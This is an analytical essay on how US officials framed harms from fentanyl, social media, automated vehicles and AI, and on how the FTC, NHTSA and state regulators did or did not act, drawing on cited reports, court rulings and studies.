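On December 15, 2025, Trump signed an order designating illegal fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), describes the drug as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". Under the order, the defense secretary and the attorney general must decide whether the threat justifies giving the Justice Department military resources. DEA head Terrance Cole called fentanyl "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case" in *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025).

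Filter's *Trump Designates Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction* reports that federal officials had promoted the idea for at least seven years, partly to gain access to money for countering such weapons. Trump's order came while the administration was defending military strikes on Venezuelan boats that it accused of carrying drugs. PolitiFact found that the administration's link between fentanyl and Venezuela was false. Most fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexico and is commonly made with Chinese chemicals.

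At the signing, Trump said that 200,000 to 300,000 people were dying every year. CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2003–2023* gives a rate of 31.3 deaths per 100,000 people in 2023, which works out to about 105,000 deaths from all drugs combined. Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, fell between 2022 and 2023, while the death rates for cocaine and for stimulants such as methamphetamine rose. Calling fentanyl a foreign weapon directs investigators toward smugglers and chemical suppliers, and gives them less reason to ask which other drugs are killing people or whether patients can get treatment.

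The order can't have caused the loss of DAWN, which had closed six months earlier. The administration also hasn't consistently treated opioids as a foreign attack. In January 2026 it canceled $1.9 billion in SAMHSA grants but soon reversed the cuts. According to GHAI (2026), an advocacy group, the administration's May 2026 drug strategy describes addiction as a chronic, treatable disease and promises wider access to medication for opioid addiction and to naloxone, which reverses overdoses.

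## Which social media harms did federal agencies pursue, and when?

Social media allows a closer comparison than opioids, because officials described the same companies in two ways within a few years. Their descriptions of opioids changed over two decades, while the drugs also changed. President Trump and his allies said platforms such as Facebook and Twitter censored conservatives, while President Biden and his surgeon general said platforms were harming young people's mental health. The FTC could have investigated either problem, but its main study in those years was largely about privacy.

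### The White House complaint form

In August 2018 Trump said the White House had "literally thousands and thousands of complaints coming in" about Google, Facebook and Twitter. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Techdirt's *White House Insisted It Had 16,000 Complaints Of Social Media Bias*, officials told him they had no such records.

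On May 15, 2019, the White House began collecting complaints about social media through an online form. It told visitors that "too many Americans" had lost accounts over unclear violations, and asked anyone who suspected political bias to "share your story with President Trump" (The Washington Times (2019)). People gave their names and contact details and could attach screenshots. The form also asked them to sign up for Trump's email newsletters (Engadget, *White House requests reports of 'censorship' and your email address* (2019)), so it was useful to the White House even if no one investigated the complaints.

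A year later, Twitter added fact-checks to two of Trump's tweets. On May 28, 2020, he signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Online Censorship* (2020). The order cites "over 16,000" complaints received through the form, but it also refers to "tens of thousands" of Americans who had reported censorship, without giving a source for the larger number.

Under the order, the White House would send the complaints to the Justice Department and the FTC. The FTC had to "consider" both acting against platforms that restricted speech in ways that contradicted their public promises and publishing a report on the complaints. The attorney general had to form a working group on enforcing state laws and collect information on practices such as algorithms that suppress users because of their politics. The order gave the FTC a set of complaints and a legal theory for using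 them, which went well beyond a signal. But the FTC could comply by considering these steps and taking neither.

The FTC took no public action on the complaints. When the journalist Ryan Singel requested them later in 2020, the agency replied that the White House had never sent them. It had found only 10 complaints on the subject in Consumer Sentinel, its own database of consumer reports. Masnick published four of the 10, and all four mention the executive order, though one is mainly about a dispute over teaching methods. So the order seems to have prompted complaints to the FTC, but very few.

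In August 2020 the FTC chairman, Joe Simons, a Republican appointed by Trump, told a Senate committee why he was not acting: "Our authority focuses on commercial speech, not political content curation" (Benton Institute, *FTC Lacks Authority To Police Platforms' Content Moderation Policies, Chairman Simons Says*). Politico then reported that the White House had interviewed a possible replacement (The Hill, *Officials interviewing to replace FTC chair who has resisted Trump's crackdown*). Simons kept his job until January 2021, a clear example of how protection from removal could help a commissioner resist White House pressure.

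Trump had more control over appointments at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). His order had directed the Commerce Department to petition the FCC for new rules on platforms' legal immunity. Trump withdrew Commissioner Michael O'Rielly's renomination soon after O'Rielly suggested that the First Amendment prohibited such rules. He then nominated Nathan Simington, who had reportedly helped write the order (MediaPost's *Trump's FCC Pick Pushed For Social Media Crackdown*). The FCC had not adopted any rules on immunity when Trump left office, and Biden revoked the order in May 2021.

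### What 16,000 complaints can show

The number of complaints doesn't show how common bias is, because it depends on how many people were treated unfairly, how many wrongly believe they were, and how likely each group is to complain. Suppose platforms restrict 10 million posts and accounts in a year. If none of these decisions is politically biased, but one affected user in 625 suspects bias and fills in the form, the White House gets 16,000 complaints. If 100,000 of the decisions are biased and 16 percent of those users complain, it also gets 16,000.

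Checking every complaint would remove some errors. Nick Heer of the blog Pixel Envy remembers people treating the form as a joke and sending in phony stories (*The White House Insisted It Had Thousands of Social Media Bias Complaints*). But even honest users usually see only what happened to their own posts. Showing political bias requires knowing whether the platform left up similar posts from the other side, and a complaint form doesn't collect those. The White House also had no total to compare the complaints against, such as the number of posts that platforms had removed.

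Mosleh and colleagues came closer to properly testing for political bias in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024). They followed 9,000 Twitter accounts that had shared hashtags supporting Trump or Biden before the 2020 election. Twitter later suspended the Trump supporters' accounts 4.4 times as often. Those accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced very unequal suspensions. Unequal suspension rates alone aren't enough to show political bias, though the study doesn't prove that Twitter's rules were neutral in practice. CSMaP, New York University's center for social media and politics, reached a similar conclusion about the research as a whole.

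### The 2025 censorship inquiry

In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, the FTC under Andrew Ferguson asked the public for accounts of "tech censorship". "Tech firms should not be bullying their users," Ferguson said in the FTC's announcement. The first question in the *Request for Public Comment Regarding Technology Platform Censorship* was "under what circumstances" platforms had restricted users because of their speech or affiliations. In *A Comment on the Comment Call*, the researcher Renée DiResta objected that Ferguson was asking how platforms censored people rather than whether they did. Other questions were more open, including whether platforms had followed their own policies and whether the benefits to consumers justified a restriction.

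The FTC had received more than 2,600 comments by May 19, two days before the deadline, according to Axios (2025). This is far fewer than the 16,000 complaints of 2019, but the difference doesn't show that bias declined, because the two requests differed in wording, publicity and effort required. Commenters could remain anonymous and did not have to provide evidence. DiResta noticed that the FTC had moderated the comments and withheld one from a user complaining that TikTok moderated posts for profanity.

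The comments could still help an investigator. Influencers who promoted gun rights or the QAnon conspiracy theory said platforms had suspended them, but so did people angry about the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. A bipartisan group of political consultants complained about constantly changing political advertising rules. These complaints suggest that unexplained decisions and unpredictable rules affect users of every political view. The FTC might be able to act on that problem under its usual authority if a company had promised users something different. The request also invited comments from current and former employees, who could know things about a company's motives that users don't.

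People also had some reason to suspect political pressure on platforms. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Congress in an August 2024 letter that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed the company to remove some COVID-19 content. The FTC asked about this kind of pressure in one of its questions.

### The demand to Media Matters

The FTC used its compulsory powers against groups that had criticized or rated media companies. In November 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, had reported that advertisements for major brands were appearing next to antisemitic posts on X, formerly Twitter. Elon Musk, who owned X, threatened a "thermonuclear" lawsuit. Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, then a private citizen, noted on X that there were more than two dozen conservative state attorneys general. Missouri's attorney general replied within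 hours that his team was looking into the matter, and Texas's announced an investigation the next day. Federal courts later blocked both states' demands for documents, finding them likely retaliation for speech.

*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a D.C. Circuit order, describes how the FTC came to investigate Media Matters. In November 2024 Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, promised to investigate advertiser boycotts and stand up to "the radical left". Ten days later he got the job of chairman. On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page civil investigative demand for budgets, editorial methods and documents about 13 other organizations that tracked or rated websites. Musk had already singled out most of these organizations. The FTC left out the legally required explanation of the suspected violation.

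A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025, and in October two of three appeals judges refused to lift the injunction. They relied partly on public statements by Ferguson and his senior staff as evidence of a motive to retaliate. They also stressed that the finding was tentative and the facts were probably unique. Officials who publicly name a target may therefore make an investigation more likely, while also making it easier to stop in court.

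The FTC said it was investigating whether companies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising. In April 2026 it withdrew its demands to Media Matters and two services that rate news sites, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026)). It said it no longer needed the documents because it had settled with three large advertising agencies, which agreed not to consider a media company's political views when buying advertising unless a client told them to (MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*). The settlements partly support the FTC's account, since they show that it was also pursuing the companies that bought the advertising. But Media Matters (2026) argued that the FTC had dropped its appeal to avoid losing, and announced a binding agreement that the FTC would never send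 it a similar demand. NewsGuard's case was still before the D.C. Circuit in October 2026.

Framing alone doesn't easily explain why the FTC responded differently in 2020 and 2025. Trump made much the same claim about censorship both times, and in 2020 he backed it with a formal order. The biggest difference was who ran the agency. Simons thought political speech was outside the FTC's authority, whereas Ferguson, before becoming chairman, had promised to investigate boycotts. This fits Mattioli's argument that presidents influence enforcement mainly by choosing people who already agree with them. Trump's firing of two commissioners in March 2025 would also have made it riskier to refuse. The FTC later took up the same theme in a statement on ideological bias in AI.

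### Social media and young people

In his State of the Union address on March 1, 2022, Biden said that platforms must answer for "the national experiment they're conducting on our children for profit". He repeated the charge in 2023. That May, Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory, *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*. He wrote that up to 95 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used social media and that there was not yet enough evidence to call it safe for them. In a New York Times essay in June 2024, he asked Congress to require a warning label, as it had for cigarettes.

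Health agencies responded mainly with guidance and research. When Biden gave the 2022 speech, the White House announced a national center on social media and mental health, which SAMHSA set up later that year. On the day of Murthy's advisory, the administration created a task force on children's online health and safety. The task force's July 2024 report offered best practices for families and guidance for companies. Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, referred readers to the report.

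The CDC added a question about how often students use social media to its 2023 Youth Risk Behavior Survey, a national questionnaire for high schools. About 77 percent said they used it at least several times a day, and those students reported bullying and persistent sadness more often than others did. The data were new and useful, but a survey that questions each student once can't show whether social media made them sad. The Surgeon General's advisory probably had little influence on the new question, because the CDC has to prepare and clear its questionnaires well in advance. In December 2022, Congress also passed a law directing the NIH to fund research on how technology affects children.

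On December 14, 2020, more than a year before Biden's speech, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to nine companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Snap and the owner of TikTok. Nine was just below the number of companies that would have required White House approval. The FTC asked how the companies collected personal data, chose which content and advertisements to show, and measured users' engagement, and how these practices affected children and teenagers (FTC). The commissioners approved the orders 4-1, and two Democrats and a Republican issued a joint statement in support.

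Trump's censorship order came before those 6(b) orders, so it could have influenced them. The 6(b) orders included questions about content moderation, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC 6(b) Orders Start a Broad Investigation of Privacy Practices*. But those questions were a small part of a very broad study, and members of Congress had been pressing the FTC to look at apps with many child users (*How Will the FTC Respond to Pressures to Regulate Social Media?*). In 2019 the FTC and New York's attorney general had also reached a $170 million settlement with YouTube over children's data. The FTC's own recent work explains the study's emphasis on privacy at least as well as Trump's statements do.

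The companies had 45 days to answer, but the FTC did not publish its staff report until September 2024. The report described "vast surveillance" of users and found that companies often treated teenagers like adults. All five commissioners voted to issue it, though two wrote partial dissents (Mintz (2024)). The report cites research linking social media to poor mental health, but the FTC had not studied that link itself. By 2024, Murthy's advisory gave staff a reason to emphasize teenagers in their conclusions, but it could not change the questions, which were mostly about data and which companies had answered more than three years earlier.

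The FTC also pursued a social media harm that neither president said much about. In March 2023 it sent 6(b) orders to eight platforms about fraudulent advertising, after consumers reported losing more than $1.2 billion in 2022 to scams that began on social media. Those reports share some of the weaknesses of the White House form, since many victims never complain. But people who lose money to a fake shop usually know it and can say how much they lost.

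### Did the officials go beyond the evidence?

Some of the best evidence that social media harms mental health comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges one group at a time. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges that didn't yet. After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by about a fifth as much as it typically does after a job loss. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid some of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving improved users' emotional state slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Both studies looked at college students or adults, so neither directly tests the effect on younger teenagers.

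Cheng and colleagues (2025) at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years. Pupils who spent more time on social media than they usually did had no more symptoms of anxiety or depression later. The study relied on pupils' own reports of their use, and it could have missed harm from particular content because it measured time spent rather than what pupils saw. In December 2023, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

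Murthy's 2023 advisory was mostly consistent with this evidence. In it, he acknowledged that social media helps some young people and called for more research. But in his 2024 essay, he called social media an important contributor to a mental health emergency, which the studies of teenagers don't clearly support. He also repeated a finding that more than three hours of use a day doubles the risk of anxiety and depression symptoms. That finding came from an observational study, so other differences between heavy and light users could explain it. Still, a government can reasonably warn parents before scientists have settled the question. Claims that platforms systematically censored conservatives had weaker support, because officials presented complaints as proof of bias without comparing how platforms treated similar posts.

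### What the states did

State attorneys general, who do not answer to the president, began investigating social media's effects on mental health before Biden's speech. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research that former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. In one study, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. That November a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram. They announced an investigation of TikTok on March 2, 2022, the day after Biden's State of the Union address. Because the Instagram investigation came first, the timing of the TikTok investigation is weak evidence that the speech prompted it.

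In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and others filed their own cases. The states sued after Murthy's advisory, but they had been investigating for almost two years. State officials also tried to influence federal policy when 42 attorneys general urged Congress in September 2024 to adopt Murthy's label. The European Union, where American officials have even less influence, opened cases in 2024 over whether TikTok and Meta's platforms were addictive for children. This many independent authorities, from both parties and abroad, were probably not following the White House. The leaked research and parents' complaints better explain their actions.

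The states are a weaker comparison on censorship. At least one attorney general was already investigating platforms for censorship in 2021, while Biden was president, according to Mondaq's *FTC Takes Step to End Tyranny of Big Tech with RFI*. So Republican officials did not need a White House request to take up the issue. But Missouri's quick reply to Miller shows that elected attorneys general can respond to their party's leaders even though the president can't fire them.

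Concern about children also survived the 2025 change of administration, unlike the censorship inquiry, which did not survive the change in 2021. The FTC had planned a workshop on technology companies and children's attention under Biden. Ferguson kept the event, gave it a title about how "Big Tech" firms exploit children and hurt families, and held it in June 2025.

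## What did regulators learn about automated vehicles once crashes had to be reported?

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain automated-vehicle crashes within days. This gives it a steadier source of information than the FTC had on social media, where the agency relied on people to complain or leak research, or on its own decision to send questionnaires. The Biden administration introduced the crash-reporting requirement, and the second Trump administration kept a lighter version while promising to remove barriers to self-driving cars. This history gives some idea of whether compulsory data can keep an agency investigating after the political message changes.

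### The 94 percent claim

For years federal officials promoted automated vehicles by citing the statistic that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error. According to Vice, NHTSA described this on its website as a "critical and tragic fact" and said the vehicles' potential to save lives was rooted in it. Streetsblog (2020) reported that officials as senior as Elaine Chao, President Trump's transportation secretary, cited human error as the cause of crashes. The statistic was still on NHTSA's website a year after President Biden took office.

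The 94 percent figure comes from a crash-causation survey that Congress had required. NHTSA investigated 6,949 crashes between 2005 and 2007, of which 5,470 made up a nationally representative sample. For each crash, investigators chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the collision imminent. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) reported that they assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes. In a passage that Streetsblog quotes, the agency warned that the critical reason was often only the last failure in a chain and was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

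Suppose a driver takes an unlit bend too fast on worn tires and hits a tree. The critical reason would probably be the driver's speed. The headline figure would not reflect the lighting, the tires or the tree, though changing any of them might have prevented the crash or made it survivable.

The figure is even less useful for judging automation, because the survey covered cars that people drove and has no information about the mistakes software would make in their place. Many of the drivers' errors were also choices, such as speeding, which an automated car avoids only if its maker programs it to be more cautious than its passengers might like. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, re-examined crashes from the same survey. It estimated that automated vehicles would prevent about a third of those crashes if their only advantages were perceiving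 hazards better than people and never becoming incapacitated.

The most prominent critic was Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate. It is separate from the Transportation Department, so Homendy was free to contradict the department in public. In January 2022 she called NHTSA's use of the statistic "dangerous" in an Associated Press story that Sentinel Colorado carried. She countered that NTSB investigators look at the vehicle, the road and the regulator as well as the driver. NHTSA removed the statistic from its materials around that time, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

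In June 2021, when NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes, its website still listed human error as the cause of nearly all crashes. The agency backed away from that claim only later, so the change does not explain the reporting requirement.

### Voluntary reports and the Uber death

Between 2016 and 2020, federal officials collected little information about how automated vehicles crashed. The Obama administration's 2016 guidance, which the Trump administration revised in 2017, invited companies to describe their safety practices in voluntary reports and let them decide what to include. California required companies testing on its roads to report collisions, but there was no national equivalent. The quarterly reports that manufacturers already sent to NHTSA were not designed to show whether software had been steering.

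In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, who was supposed to take over if something went wrong, was watching a show on her phone. But Uber had not programmed the vehicle to recognize that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, and it had disabled the automatic emergency braking that could have prevented the crash. Homendy (2022) described these failures in a speech and added that Uber might have attributed the collision to human error and not investigated it.

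An investigator who had to choose one critical reason for the crash could well have picked the operator's inattention, and the crash would then have counted as an argument for automation.

The NTSB recommended in 2019 that NHTSA make the safety reports compulsory, but they were still voluntary when Trump left office in January 2021. The 94 percent claim gave officials a reason to wait, because if people cause nearly every crash, delaying automated vehicles looks more dangerous than knowing little about them. But there were also few automated vehicles on the road, and Congress had failed to pass a law on them. The claim stayed on the website under Biden without preventing compulsory reports, so it can't have been the main obstacle.

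### What companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order applies only to companies the agency names, not to ordinary drivers. As of May 2026, there were 106 of these companies, including carmakers, truck makers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia.

The order covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed at the same time while a human stays fully engaged. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, and so is its Full Self-Driving (FSD), despite the name. The order also covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis use one.

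Companies have to report a crash only if it happened on a public road and the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before impact and the end of the crash. The 30-second window stops them from leaving out a crash just because the system handed control back at the last moment.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), gives companies five calendar days to report a crash in which someone died or went to a hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, a crash that leaves any vehicle needing a tow is also due within five days, and many less serious crashes are due by the middle of the following month. The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A company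 that fails to report can owe up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The company must bracket the words it wants to hide in the written account and justify the request. Consumer Reports (2026), the nonprofit product-testing group, argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

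The redactions hamper outside researchers more than investigators, because NHTSA can read the full reports. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash on Route 55 that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla confirmed in its report that driver assistance was on, but redacted other details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) found the same problem in further reports.

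### Counts without miles

NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year on Level 2 systems, the kind of driver assistance found in Teslas and other cars, and 5,400 on automated driving systems, the kind used in robotaxis. These totals don't show which kind of vehicle crashes more often, because companies must report many minor crashes only for automated driving systems, and the order doesn't collect the number of miles either kind drove. A company with 50 crashes in 50 million miles would report five times as many crashes as one with 10 in a million miles, though its crash rate is a tenth as high.

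NHTSA defended the lack of mileage data in its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency said the order is an early-warning system and is not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It added that collecting total mileage would create more work for companies, and that investigators can request it once they open a case. This is a fair answer for finding defects, since a few similar crashes can justify a closer look whatever the mileage. It is less satisfactory when officials promote the vehicles with safety claims, because the public has no federal figures to check those claims against.

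Companies also differ in how many of their own crashes they hear about. The NTSB found that Ford learned of a fatal San Antonio crash involving its BlueCruise system two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, a month later, when NTSB investigators called. Ford collected data from its vehicles to evaluate the system, but had not designed that collection to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any company that can monitor its vehicles to look for crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source. It does, but that doesn't help if no information reaches the company. As a result, a company that monitors its cars closely can end up with a worse-looking record than one that doesn't.

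### From crash reports to investigations

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, about six weeks after ordering companies to report crashes, because Teslas had struck vehicles at emergency scenes. It already knew of 11 such crashes, so the order did not prompt the investigation, although later reports added to the evidence. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. It excluded about half, for reasons such as too little data or another driver being at fault, and analyzed the remaining 467. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.

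NHTSA examined why so many drivers in those 211 crashes had stopped paying attention, and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep them engaged. The survey behind the 94 percent claim would probably have assigned most of those crashes to the driver. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to play a part. Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. When NHTSA closed the original case, it opened a new inquiry into whether that remedy was good enough.

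The order had a clearer effect on an investigation of FSD. In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how the system performs in poor visibility, after finding four crashes in such conditions in reports filed under the order. In March 2026, more than a year into Trump's second term, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA said it learned of seven from reports under the order or from the media, two from the manufacturer, and none from complaints to its own defects office.

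Complaints were unlikely to reveal this problem. A driver whose car hits something in bright sun may have no idea that glare had blinded the cameras, and can't tell that other cars have crashed in the same way. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that investigators also suspect Tesla of underreporting related crashes, so the count of nine may be too low.

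Crash reporting also affected robotaxi companies. By 2023, NHTSA had used the data to encourage several voluntary recalls of automated driving equipment, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

### The 2025 amendment

One of Trump's transition teams had recommended eliminating the order, according to a Reuters story that Consumer Reports cited. Instead, NHTSA amended it in April 2025 as part of a new framework for automated vehicles. Sedgwick (2025) lists the framework's three principles as prioritizing safety, removing unnecessary regulatory barriers and enabling commercial deployment.

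| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent reports | Due within one day | Due within five days |
| Level 2 crash in which a tow-away is the only listed consequence | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Automated driving system that another vehicle hits, with damage of $1,000 or less and no serious consequence | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Several companies responsible for the same vehicle | Each reports | One report is usually enough |
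| Month with no crashes | Company must say so | No report needed |

NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Some of what NHTSA dropped does seem unnecessary. A monthly form filed when nothing has happened is little use to a defect investigator, and duplicate reports make the data harder to read.

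The decision to stop requiring reports of minor crashes is more debatable. NHTSA argues, based on thousands of past reports, that reports of minor "fender benders" are seldom useful. But a car that brakes for no reason may cause many light rear-end collisions, which companies no longer have to report, before it causes a serious one. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the automated vehicle is stationary. It relies on complaints, news stories and the more severe cases to detect such problems. Consumer Reports objected that the amendment cut some useful reporting without doing much about companies that underreport.

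The number of crashes that disappeared from the record is hard to measure. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319 under the previous version, but this measures paperwork rather than crashes. The data files have used different fields since June 2025, and NHTSA warns that some totals count the same crash more than once. A drop in reports could therefore come from the new thresholds or from fewer duplicates, and a growing fleet could hide the drop.

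In 2026, NHTSA needed OMB's approval to continue collecting the reports, which gave it a chance to weaken the order further. One commenter asked it to drop Level 2 systems from the order. NHTSA refused because those reports had informed "numerous NHTSA investigations", and it kept the order unchanged. It also argued that a consistent federal requirement would help replace what it called an onerous patchwork of state laws. NHTSA could therefore use the administration's deregulatory message to justify keeping the data as well as trimming it.

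### Tesla and Waymo in late 2026

Tesla faced several open federal inquiries in late 2026. In July NHTSA sent the company a new demand for documents in the visibility case (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)). NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into FSD running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. That investigation covers 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua story in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal and others had urged NHTSA to investigate FSD in September 2025, so congressional pressure may have contributed to the decision.

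On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. That same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency acted on public information and did not wait for a crash.

The main Waymo investigation did not begin with crash reports either. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus with flashing lights, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo recalled its software that December and said it had finished installing the fix on November 17. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified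 happened after that date. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*), so the order would not have required the company to report these incidents. NHTSA is still examining whether the fix was adequate.

Later in November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, one because its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes and the other because they started moving again while police officers were signaling them to wait. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. Days earlier, California's motor vehicle department had barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo described the recalls as a standard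 part of its approach to safety. California's action suggests that concern about the vehicles did not depend on what federal officials were saying.

NHTSA also investigated smaller companies. In May 2026 it opened a case on Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, only one of which involved a minor injury. Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*). The company said its incidents had become less frequent relative to its mileage, but nobody can check this from the order's data. In September NHTSA began investigating comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance equipment, over five crashes into stopped vehicles in which three people died, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

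The official message had become more mixed by then. In June 2026 the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. But in July the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with emergency services, as Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described plans for new rules on how the vehicles behave. Officials seem to have responded to incidents, much as LaHood did with Toyota.

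### Did the data keep the investigations going?

Mandatory crash reports probably kept NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility going. The agency found the first four crashes through the reports, and later evidence gave it grounds to upgrade the investigation even though the administration wanted to speed up deployment of automated vehicles. Without the reports, NHTSA might never have noticed the pattern in the crashes.

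The school bus case is evidence that NHTSA can also investigate without compulsory reports. Witnesses can see and film a robotaxi passing a school bus. But when glare blinds a camera in a private car, the resulting crash may look like an ordinary driver's mistake. Compulsory reporting therefore matters most where outsiders can't see what the software did, as in a private conversation with a chatbot.

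The change in message was also less hostile to investigations than the phrase "removing barriers" suggests. Safety was the first principle of the 2025 framework, and no senior official appears to have told NHTSA to leave Tesla or Waymo alone. We don't know whether the investigations would have survived a more hostile message, such as a president calling the crashes a hoax. NHTSA has always answered to the president, so no independent commission protected the crash-reporting order.

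The order is still vulnerable. It expires in April 2028, three years after the latest amendment, and NHTSA changed it in 2025 with a document signed by its chief counsel. The agency now plans to turn the order into a regulation, which a later administration could repeal only after public notice and comment. That administration could also face a lawsuit if its reasons were poor.

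## How have US officials described the harms of AI since 2023?

Officials under several presidents promoted automated vehicles as a way to prevent crashes, but they have agreed far less about AI in general. President Biden warned in 2023 about discrimination, fraud and dangerous weapons. President Trump and his advisers spent most of 2025 warning about politically biased models and excessive regulation. By the fall of 2026, Trump was asking companies to make sure their models didn't break into other people's computers.

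| Date | Official statement | Danger given most prominence |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden's order on safe AI | Discrimination, fraud and threats to national security |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump's order on removing barriers | Ideological bias in AI systems |
| February 11, 2025 | Vice President Vance's speech in Paris | Excessive regulation |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan and "woke AI" order | Regulation, and diversity policies that distort AI's answers |
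| August 2025 | David Sacks's podcast remark | A "moral panic" about chatbots |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump's order on state AI laws | Conflicting state laws |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump's order on innovation and security | Cyberattacks and theft by adversaries |
| September 29, 2026 | Accord with six AI companies | Hacking, biological and chemical threats |

### Biden's order

In the opening paragraph of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", put people out of work, stifle competition and threaten national security. The first of the order's eight principles covered safety and security, including dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Another covered civil rights, and there Biden referred to discrimination in hiring, housing and health care.

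Biden did not mention children in either place, nor adults who come to depend on a chatbot or develop delusions while using one. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time. But he promised to enforce consumer-protection law against "other harms from AI", which allowed agencies to add more harms later.

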